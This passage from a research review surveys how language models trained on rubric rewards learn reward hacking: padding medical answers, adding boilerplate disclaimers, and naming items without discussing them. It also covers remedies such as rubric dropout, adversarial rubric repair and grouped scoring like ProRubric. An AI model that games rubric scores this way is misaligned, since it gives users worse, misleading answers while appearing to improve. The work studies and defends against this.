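A developer can stop training before exploitation outweighs improvement, but the training score doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that can be computed without an outside judge. They sample ten answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

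In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) change the reward instead. At each training step they remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, dropping the same ones for every answer to a prompt so that the answers remain comparable. They trained Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it on two benchmarks using each benchmark's own rubrics. In the table, "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

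| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with dropout removing half the criteria. Stopping training at the peak would have been far better than either, so dropout is most useful to a developer who has no better judge to find the peak. On medical prompts, removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none. These figures come from one run per setting.

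Dropout may work by making the reward for tricks less reliable. Suppose two answers each lead a third by 4 points, one because of a single heavy criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism. It fits what they saw late in ordinary training, when answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

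Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of removing criteria at random. If three criteria state the same requirement, independently removing each one with 50% probability eliminates the requirement only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together gave better results than removing them independently, in both fields and at all three model sizes.

*MetaRubric* tests whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers from training, deleting everything that could satisfy a criterion the judge had credited. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content in place, they gave it in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some of the original credits may have been wrong, leaving little relevant content to delete, so the test probably overstates how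 often judges ignore a deletion. Even so, the judges clearly gave many credits for something other than the required content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent. The criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives, but the judge credits an answer that only notes that guidelines differ between regions.

The training method in *MetaRubric* therefore has the judge give three scores for each criterion, based on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required information and has evidence for it. Only the lowest score counts. The method also rewrites unclear criteria during training, adjusts their weights, and rewards answers that let a small model answer multiple-choice questions about the case.

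With Qwen3 8B, this method scored 76.8% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, compared with 70.0% for GRPO with an ordinary judge. But three other training algorithms without these additions scored 76.2% to 76.6%. On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, the method scored 10.3, GRPO 7.2 and the best alternative 9.7. Removing the evidence checks lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on that test by 1.2 points. The checks seem to help a little, though each figure comes from one run.

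### Better by the rubric, worse overall

Better judging cannot give credit for a property that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model from the strong-judge run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

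| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three panel members agreed on the direction, but the size of the reversal depends partly on their instructions. They had to rate the five listed qualities before giving an overall score, so the overall score was not a purely holistic judgement. They also had to score a response that listed many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This rule puts the trained model at a disadvantage, because its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

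Length may also explain much of the fall in factual correctness. That rating is based on the number of errors (5 for one or two wrong claims, 3 for three or four), so a longer answer gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is wrong. In a separate count of claims, answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to have more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was not higher (−0.01). More false claims may still leave a patient worse off.

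In science, the trained model did somewhat better, winning 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric. Overall quality also fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points against 2.26 in medicine and 0.31 against 1.65 in science. Better judging therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The signal for when to stop training doesn't reveal the problem either, because the gap kept closing until the end of the strong-judge runs.

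The reversal was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. A likely reason is that answers to these prompts grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller fall with HealthBench's rubrics, which put more weight on penalties. Those rubrics can't explain it, because the same model, trained on the other rubrics, wrote these answers, and the panel rated them without seeing any rubric.

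### Why faults are harder to list than contents

The training rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what they ask the judge to check. *Presence criteria*, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. *Absence criteria*, which reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content, had 8.6%. Over the strong-judge medical run, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can earn those points by ending every answer with the same advice to see a doctor.

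An expert can list what a good answer contains by reading one, but can't list every possible fault. A migraine summary needs perhaps ten facts. It could falsely claim that the tablet is safe for years, works for children, suits pregnant women or prevents strokes, or it could be repetitive, evasive or irrelevant. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) describe a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide. It awards points for saying that the gas turns limewater milky, and an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid still gets full marks.

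A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers every false claim, but the judge must check every sentence, which brings back much of the difficulty that the list was meant to remove. A yes-or-no test also does little to deter false claims. If 5% of a policy's claims are false, independently of each other, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims 21% of the time. If the criterion is worth 2 points, the extra 20 claims lose 0.8 points on average, so adding them still raises the expected score if they satisfy one more criterion worth 1 point. And once an answer contains one false claim, further ones don't lower its score. Deducting points for each false claim would avoid this, if the judge can find them all.

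The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rubrics with more absence criteria to see whether quality held up. They also ran each configuration once, and all the assessors were language models. To test the explanation, they suggest reweighting the criteria, adding penalties or updating the rubric during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes reward hacking to the weighted sum itself, which lets success on easy criteria make up for failure on critical ones.

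A property can also decline when it is on the list but has little weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3 4B on chat prompts and tracked groups of criteria separately. The total score kept rising while the score on conciseness criteria fell steadily. The policy met more of the other criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant content. This differs from the crowding-out in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because the policy gave up brevity itself to make room for more content.

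### Looking for gaps before training

Gaps in a rubric are hard to find by reading it. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) damaged each of 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, treating missing criteria and "hackable" criteria as separate faults. Claude Opus 4.8, shown the task and either a damaged or an intact rubric, correctly named the fault or reported that there was none 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the intact rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier based on 17 measurements identified the fault in 75.0% of the damaged rubrics, but it compared each one with its undamaged original, which a developer with a faulty rubric doesn't have.

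Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps by attacking the rubric:

1. A language model writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion despite a serious fault.
2. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a second judge confirms that the fault is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are intact.
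4. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no change.

For example, a rubric's only criterion might be that the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the revision adds a criterion for the location. The same procedure finds criteria worded so loosely that a wrong answer can satisfy them.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacking model described possible faults without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%, which fits the finding that models are poor at spotting faults by inspection. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.4 to 4.7.

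The benefit in training was smaller. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three models and measured each in five ways. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 33.6% with repaired rubrics, compared with 30.2% with unrepaired rubrics, 32.4% with the best competing method and 28.9% without training. They didn't measure whether the policy exploited the repaired rubrics less. The attacks also come from a model other than the policy, so they may miss faults that the policy finds later.

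### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues use the policy's own answers to find criteria missing from the rubric. At each step, they pair eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria, which count towards the reward immediately.

They justify this with a bound on the training update. If the target is a weighted sum of listed and missing criteria, and the judge makes no mistakes, the update differs from the correct one by at most an amount proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding one of the missing criteria to the list lowers this bound. The bound covers only a single update, so it doesn't limit how much error can build up over a whole run.

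The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B, as percentages of comparisons won. "General requirements" are fixed criteria that apply to every prompt.

| Rubric in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Written by people, fixed | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, with general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| The same, with new criteria during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

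The fixed rubric raises the win rate on AlpacaEval by 16 points before adjustment for length, but does not raise it after adjustment. New criteria raise the adjusted rate by 2.4 points over the fixed rubric, and general requirements raise it by almost as much. On Arena-Hard, new criteria do better than general requirements. In a variant that draws the comparison answers from the original model, the adjusted rate is 31.5%.

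In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) update the rubric while training a model to write long research reports using web searches. A language model reads all the answers to a prompt and writes positive criteria for newly found information and negative criteria for bad habits. One such habit was copying passages word for word from sources, which makes citations look precise. Without these updates, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew as training continued. The updates matter less than the starting rubric and the rest of the training, which together raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6.

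These methods have to add a criterion against a fault while some answers still avoid it. To limit costs, Shao and colleagues keep only the new criteria on which the answers differ most and discard those on which they don't differ at all. They would therefore discard a criterion against copying if every answer copied. Keeping it wouldn't help, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers.

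It is less clear whether a rubric improved during one run can be used to train another model from the start. In *MetaRubric*, Qwen3 4B scored 9.0 on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard when trained on the final rubric throughout, and 13.0 when the rubric changed during training. By contrast, Ye and Benton found that their later graders, which were fine-tuned on critiques, worked well from the start. Perhaps these graders kept what they had learned from earlier texts, while the final weights in *MetaRubric* emphasised the mistakes that remained late in training.

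### Recovering unlisted properties from an overall score

A developer can add an overall score that may already reflect the missing criteria, instead of writing them down. Xia, Xu and Shi take this score from the reward model Skywork. Adding it directly to the rubric's score would count the listed properties twice. They therefore group the rubric's criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style, and subtract the part of the overall score that a linear formula can predict from those dimensions. They rescale the remainder to the same variance as the other scores and add it to the rubric as another dimension.

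The table gives the share of comparisons won on Arena-Hard, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Reward in training | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.8 |
| Rubric, weighted sum | 67.4 |
| Rubric, half the criteria removed at each step | 69.5 |
| Rubric, each dimension normalised separately | 72.5 |
| Overall score alone | 77.1 |
| Weighted sum plus overall score | 78.1 |
| Normalised dimensions plus the remainder of the overall score | 79.6 |

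Most of the gain comes from the overall score. By itself it beats the weighted sum by almost 10 points, and the most elaborate way of combining it with the rubric adds another 2.5. Arena-Hard favours the overall score because it measures a model's overall preferences, which are close to what Skywork predicts. For detailed instructions, Viswanathan and colleagues got better results from checklists.

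The remainder also contains everything else the rubric doesn't explain, including Skywork's errors and biases. If the rubric accounts for most of the overall score, the remainder may be mainly noise, and rescaling would magnify it. Xia, Xu and Shi tested the method only on chat because they had no ready-made preference models for science and medicine, the fields where an expert would most want to know what a rubric leaves out.

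### Which remedy suits which failure

The remedies differ in whether they act on the judge's mistakes, the gaps in the list or both.

| Remedy | Misjudged properties | Missing properties |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout* | Makes tricks that satisfy one criterion less reliable | No direct effect |
| *MetaRubric* | Gives credit only for content that is present and supported | Adds general checks for unsupported claims, relevance and concision |
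| *Rubric Armor* | Tightens loose wording | Adds criteria before training |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Can add criteria against tricks | Adds criteria during training |
| *DR Tulu* | Can add criteria against tricks | Adds criteria during training |
| Xia, Xu and Shi | No direct effect | Adds the part of an overall score that the rubric doesn't explain |

A better judge using the same rubric can show whether a remedy in the middle column works, as Claude Sonnet did for dropout. A remedy in the last column needs a test outside the rubric, and the length-adjusted results suggest that this test should also control for length. Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model won when compared with the rubric and lost when compared without it. None of these projects repeated that comparison, so we don't know whether any of the remedies would reverse the result.

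## Does combining the scores differently help?

A developer can also keep the same judge and list but combine the scores so that easy points can't make up for a serious failure. In most experiments this gave better texts than a plain weighted sum, but in the most thorough one it recovered only about a third of the quality lost through training.

### How compensation steers training

In a weighted sum, each failure loses a fixed number of points, and a text can make up for the loss with points from any other criterion. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 1 point for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for a reminder to drink water, and the policy meets each criterion 20% of the time. Recognising an emergency is hard, so a given amount of training might raise the first rate to 30%, while the same amount could raise the second to 90%. The average score would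 gain 0.1 points from the ambulance criterion and 0.7 from the water criterion, so training favours the reminder to drink water.

Some compensation is reasonable. A patient would happily read six extra words in the migraine summary to get a true ending. The aim is therefore to block only certain trades, such as letting plain wording make up for a falsehood.

### Bending each score before adding

One approach keeps the sum but first passes each score through a curve that is steep for low scores and flat for high ones. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived such a curve for learned reward models. Each of their models gives a text a score r for one property, and the probability that people prefer the text to a reference text with score r\* is σ(r − r\*), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They call a text good on a property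 if people would prefer it to the reference. Their reward is

log σ(r₁ − r₁\*) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ\*)

Each term is the log-probability that the text is good on one property. If the judgements are independent given the text, the sum is the log-probability that the text is good on every property. With β = 1, the best policy then samples from the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being good on every property.

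In their example, one text has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw scores are log odds, which add up to 4.4 for both texts, so a plain sum treats them as equal. But the first text has an 81% chance of being good on both properties and the second only 45%, so the transformed sum favours the first by a factor of 1.8. The transformation also removes most of the reward for improving a property that is already very likely to be good. Raising the chance on one property from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a text's relative probability by 10 under the raw score and by 1.01 under the transformed one.

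Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. They scored it with a separate evaluator model, and the transformed rewards produced larger improvements than the plain sum at every strength of the KL penalty. With a weak penalty, training on the plain sum made the trained model worse again.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took a similar curve from economics, where a starving person values a loaf of bread far more than a well-fed person does. With the settings they found best, a score r becomes

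- ln(r + 1) if r is above 0, the threshold for an acceptable text;
- 2r if r is 0 or below.

They transformed only the harmlessness score. Suppose one reply scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both. The plain sum is 2 for each reply. The transformation changes the harmlessness scores to −2 and 0.69, so the sums become 1 and 1.69.

A larger model compared the replies of two versions of Gemma 2B, one trained with the curve and one with the plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the version trained with the curve 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Removing the extra penalty on low scores sharply reduced helpfulness because Gemma dodged questions, while removing the flattening of high scores changed little. The plain sum weighted both properties equally, so part of the gain might come from giving harmlessness more weight.

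These curves can help only with graded scores, not yes-or-no criteria. A yes-or-no verdict s is either 0 or 1, so any function f of it equals f(0) + (f(1) − f(0))s, which is the same verdict with a new weight plus a constant.

Graded scores can come from a judge's confidence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* scores each criterion as the log-probability that the judge answers "yes" minus the log-probability that it answers "no". With Mistral 7B as the judge, this score averaged 22 points higher for answers that met a criterion than for answers that didn't, but the gap had a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. Even with equal weights, a criterion whose gap is one standard deviation above the average therefore has about 2.5 times the influence of one whose gap is one standard deviation below it, and one very confident verdict can outweigh several hesitant ones.

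Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gap lowered the share of answer sets that the sum ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion. Clipping the scores raised the share from 75.3% to 77.2%, and from 37.0% to 42.1% with a stronger judge and longer rubrics. To clip the scores, the researchers split all the scores for a prompt into a low and a high cluster, and moved every score outside the range between the two clusters' medians to the nearer median.

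They then trained Mistral 7B on writing prompts, three times per method. On WritingBench, where a separate critic model grades the texts, the untrained model scored 43.3. Training on the raw sum raised this to 45.8, on the sum of the judge's probabilities to 48.5, and on the clipped sum to 52.2. Clipping limits how much one score can compensate for others, but it is meant to make the sum closer to a count of the criteria met, so it does not correct the formula if such a count is wrong for the target.

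### Criteria that count only together

To change how yes-or-no criteria trade off, the formula has to join them. The simplest way is to put criteria into groups and give a group's points only if the text meets all of its criteria. If qᵢ is 1 when the text meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, a group with total weight W contributes

W × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

Multiplying the scores, unlike adding them, can represent properties that are worth more together than apart, such as accuracy and completeness. A sum requires additive independence, so a gain in one property adds the same amount regardless of the other scores.

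It also changes what each criterion pays. Suppose the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others.

1. The group's average contribution is W × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.
2. If pᵢ rises by a small amount d, the contribution rises by d × W × (the product of the other probabilities).
3. That product is the probability that the text meets all the other criteria in the group.

Meeting one criterion in a group changes the reward only when all the others are also met. For example, a group might have four criteria worth 1 point each, of which the policy meets three 90% of the time and the fourth 10% of the time. Under a plain sum, an extra percentage point of success adds the same reward on any criterion. In the group, it adds 4 × 0.9³ = 2.9 times that amount on the fourth criterion and 4 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.32 times that amount on each of the others, so the same improvement raises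 the reward nine times as much on the fourth criterion as on any other.

The drawback is that a group gives almost no reward while the policy is bad at several of its criteria. If the policy meets each of the four criteria 10% of the time, the factor is 0.004. Large groups have the same problem even when each criterion is easy. A text with a 90% chance of meeting each of 30 criteria has only a 4% chance of meeting them all. In a set of eight answers, there is a 71% chance that none earns the points, in which case GRPO learns nothing from the set.

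Which properties go in each group matters as much as whether to group them. The table shows the migraine summaries scored under two groupings, both using the weights by importance. The first grouping puts the main result and the support for claims in one group, and plain words and length in another. The second puts everything except length in one group.

| Version | Target | Weighted sum | First grouping | Second grouping |
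|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six words too long | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| False ending | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The first grouping penalizes the false ending more than the sum does, but it also penalizes six extra words too heavily. It therefore still gives a higher score to a policy that writes the false version 20% of the time and the trimmed version otherwise (0.87) than to one that always writes the long version (0.67). The second grouping ranks these policies correctly, scoring them 0.82 and 0.90.

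*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a milder rule, which sets the weighted sum to zero if a text fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. A model for images and text trained this way averaged 77.7 to 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when the reward checked only the final answer. The two rewards differ in much more than this rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

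### Prerequisites between criteria

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike, but often one criterion depends on another and not the reverse. Praise for good use of evidence makes little sense if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the text gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, had a language model draw such links for each rubric before training. If the judge gives criterion i a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

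qᵢ = pᵢ × (product over its prerequisites j of qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ)

The number λ is the share of the credit that remains when the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

For example, "states the main result" could be a strong prerequisite for "explains what the result means for daily life". If the judge scores the explanation 0.9 but the main result only 0.2, the explanation's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. If the main result scores 0.95, the adjusted score is 0.86.

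Lv and colleagues trained two models three times with each rule and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. The table shows average scores.

| Aggregation | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Links, no credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Links, partial credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

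Strict blocking did worse than the plain sum, probably because one mistaken verdict then removes the credit for everything that depends on it. Over half of the gain came just from rewording the criteria so that each one states the conditions it depends on, which a developer can do without a new formula.

The links seem to matter. In the medical test, the real links gave 62.9, while rewiring them at random gave 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. But the method also removes a lot of credit that a text has earned. Where the judge passed both a criterion and its prerequisite, the adjusted score averaged 27% of the original. In 300 cases that people labelled by hand, the figure was 65%.

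The tests are rubrics too, though people who compared 250 pairs of answers also preferred those from the linked reward in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. These people were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether an expert would trust them. Lv and colleagues say their method can't recover a criterion that the rubric omits or represent alternatives, where meeting either of two criteria would be enough.

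### The ProRubric study

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, is the most detailed test of aggregation. It proposes a method called ProRubric, in which a language model sorts each medical rubric of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. The judge gives one verdict per group, and each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's original weights. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the method turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication.

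The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward, for 300 steps per run and without a KL penalty. They then scored its answers on HealthBench in two ways, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the same kind of rubric as in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that the training never used. One of these criteria is that an emergency referral must be clear and easy to find in the answer.

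| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
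| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the runs, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, compared with 50.3 at that point with ProRubric. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric model replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

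The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
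| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer can drop its key advice, mention one more item and gain more than 6 points. Grouping removes that gain, and the failure clauses impose a large penalty for the needless test. This check requires only a judge and some edited answers, so a developer could run it on any rubric.

Two controls tested other explanations. The first tripled the weight of critical criteria, dropped formatting and duplicate items, and penalised needless tests, but it didn't help. The second halved the maximum length, which made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so verbosity may be part of the problem.

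### How far the improvement goes

Every variant in the table scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, probably because the groups' scores are still summed, so writing more for each group can still raise the total. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to ProRubric in 80% of the pairs it decided, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33%.

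The strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential. Giving each group one of four grades worked about as well, which fits the poor results of strict blocking in the work on prerequisites. Treating the whole rubric as a single group did as well on appropriateness but scored 1.5 points lower on coverage. It also gave a weaker learning signal, because in about two thirds of the sets of answers, every answer received the same reward.

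In medicine, the simplest alternative did as well as the full ProRubric method. The judge read the original list and gave one score from 1 to 10, which also worked best overall for Gunjal and colleagues. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this approach reached 47.6 for appropriateness, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. ProRubric's advantage over word-for-word grouping is also uncertain, because GPT-5.6-luna scored the grouped criteria slightly higher (22.4 against 20.3).

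A KL penalty helped much more when combined with grouping. At β = 0.01, appropriateness was 48.0 and coverage 30.5 with ProRubric, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 with the sum. At β = 0.04, appropriateness returned to 53.6 with ProRubric and 49.3 with the sum, but coverage was 28.4 for both, less than 2 points above the untrained model. ProRubric with β = 0.01 is arguably the best compromise among these runs.

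Using the same rubrics only to select texts did no such damage. Fine-tuning the model on a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. It also lowered the model's score on a test of medical knowledge by 5.7 points. Still, the result suggests that the rubric scores are more trustworthy for choosing among a few ordinary answers than for a long search for the highest score, as expected from the bounds on choosing among drafts.

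The size of the fall also depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65). When the judge was a model from the same family as the training judge, the weighted sum caused a fall of 8 points instead of 28, and the variant with graded credit ended slightly above the untrained model.

### Why writing improved

The weighted sum did less harm in other fields and none in writing. The researchers used four general criteria for this comparison: whether a response deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, includes only useful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the average changes over three runs.

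| Field | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The researchers explain the falls by what each rubric rewards. Naming an item added 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue, and an amount not reliably different from zero in writing and science. Adding correct but unrequested material added 11 to 23 points in every field. In science, a policy gains little by naming things because the criteria require steps such as deriving an energy from a physical law. It has to add real content, which still makes answers longer than necessary.

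By this account, writing should have got worse too, but it improved. Its rubric awarded 18.9 points for unrequested material, and adding such material lowered the pass rate for "only useful material" by 37.5 points, the largest drop of the four. The researchers tested whether it mattered that writing models might weave extra material into the text instead of attaching it at the end. They placed the same material in both positions, and the position made little difference to the reward. The untrained model scored lowest on writing and so had the most to gain, but that doesn't explain why this incentive did no visible harm, and the improvement remains unexplained.

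The drops in science and dialogue may not mean worse answers either. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model's answers when comparing whole answers. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because it gave more weight to their extra completeness than to their length. But GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 151 of the pairs and the trained model's in 15, with no clear preference in the rest.

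### Is the sum or the list to blame?

Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in medicine and suggested that it came from missing criteria, since their rubrics contained much about what to include and little about what to avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the reversal to the weighted sum. The best evidence for that view is the word-for-word grouping, which changed no criterion and raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. The grouping's worst run scored 31.9, higher than the weighted sum's best run at 28.4.

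The other variants are weaker evidence because they also change what the judge looks at. A failure clause is in effect a new criterion. A judge that gives one score to a whole list can consider faults the list doesn't mention. Even the word-for-word grouping changes more than the formula, because the judge gave one verdict per group and may have been stricter than when judging each criterion separately.

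An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the rival view. The researchers added the same criterion to every list, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| Aggregation | Appropriateness, original list | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

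Adding one criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as grouping the original criteria. The two changes together helped more than either alone, but still left the model at least 10 points below where it started. The gain from the added criterion probably overstates how much missing properties matter, because the criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria and had the weight of an average ProRubric group. The criterion was also crude, and the training judge applied it mostly to long, detailed answers and much less to answers without their key advice.

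The two explanations are compatible. Padding an answer raises its score because each extra item adds its own points and no criterion penalizes padding. Changing either condition should reduce the gain, and the table is consistent with that. The evidence therefore supports aggregation as a cause of the reversal, but not as the only cause.

A cleaner experiment would train four models, combining two formulas with two lists. In all four, the judge would assess every criterion separately, and a program would either add the verdicts or multiply them within groups, so that the formulas differed only in their arithmetic. One list would be the original, and the other would add physicians' criteria for the training prompts, including faults to avoid. If missing criteria are the cause, the sum should work with the fuller list, and grouping should add little. A model trained on the sum should keep failing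 the physicians' criteria, even with them on the list, if the cause is compensation, because it can make up the points on other criteria. A third list, with the same number of extra criteria about what to include, would show whether any change came from the content of the new criteria or from their number. Physicians would compare whole answers to new questions, with length balanced and without seeing a rubric.

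## Does listing properties in a prompt work as well?

A developer can also skip training and put the list of properties in the prompt. This avoids the long search for a high score that made the medical answers worse, but the developer can't set how much each property counts. A model that can meet almost any single requirement may still not meet all of them in the same text.

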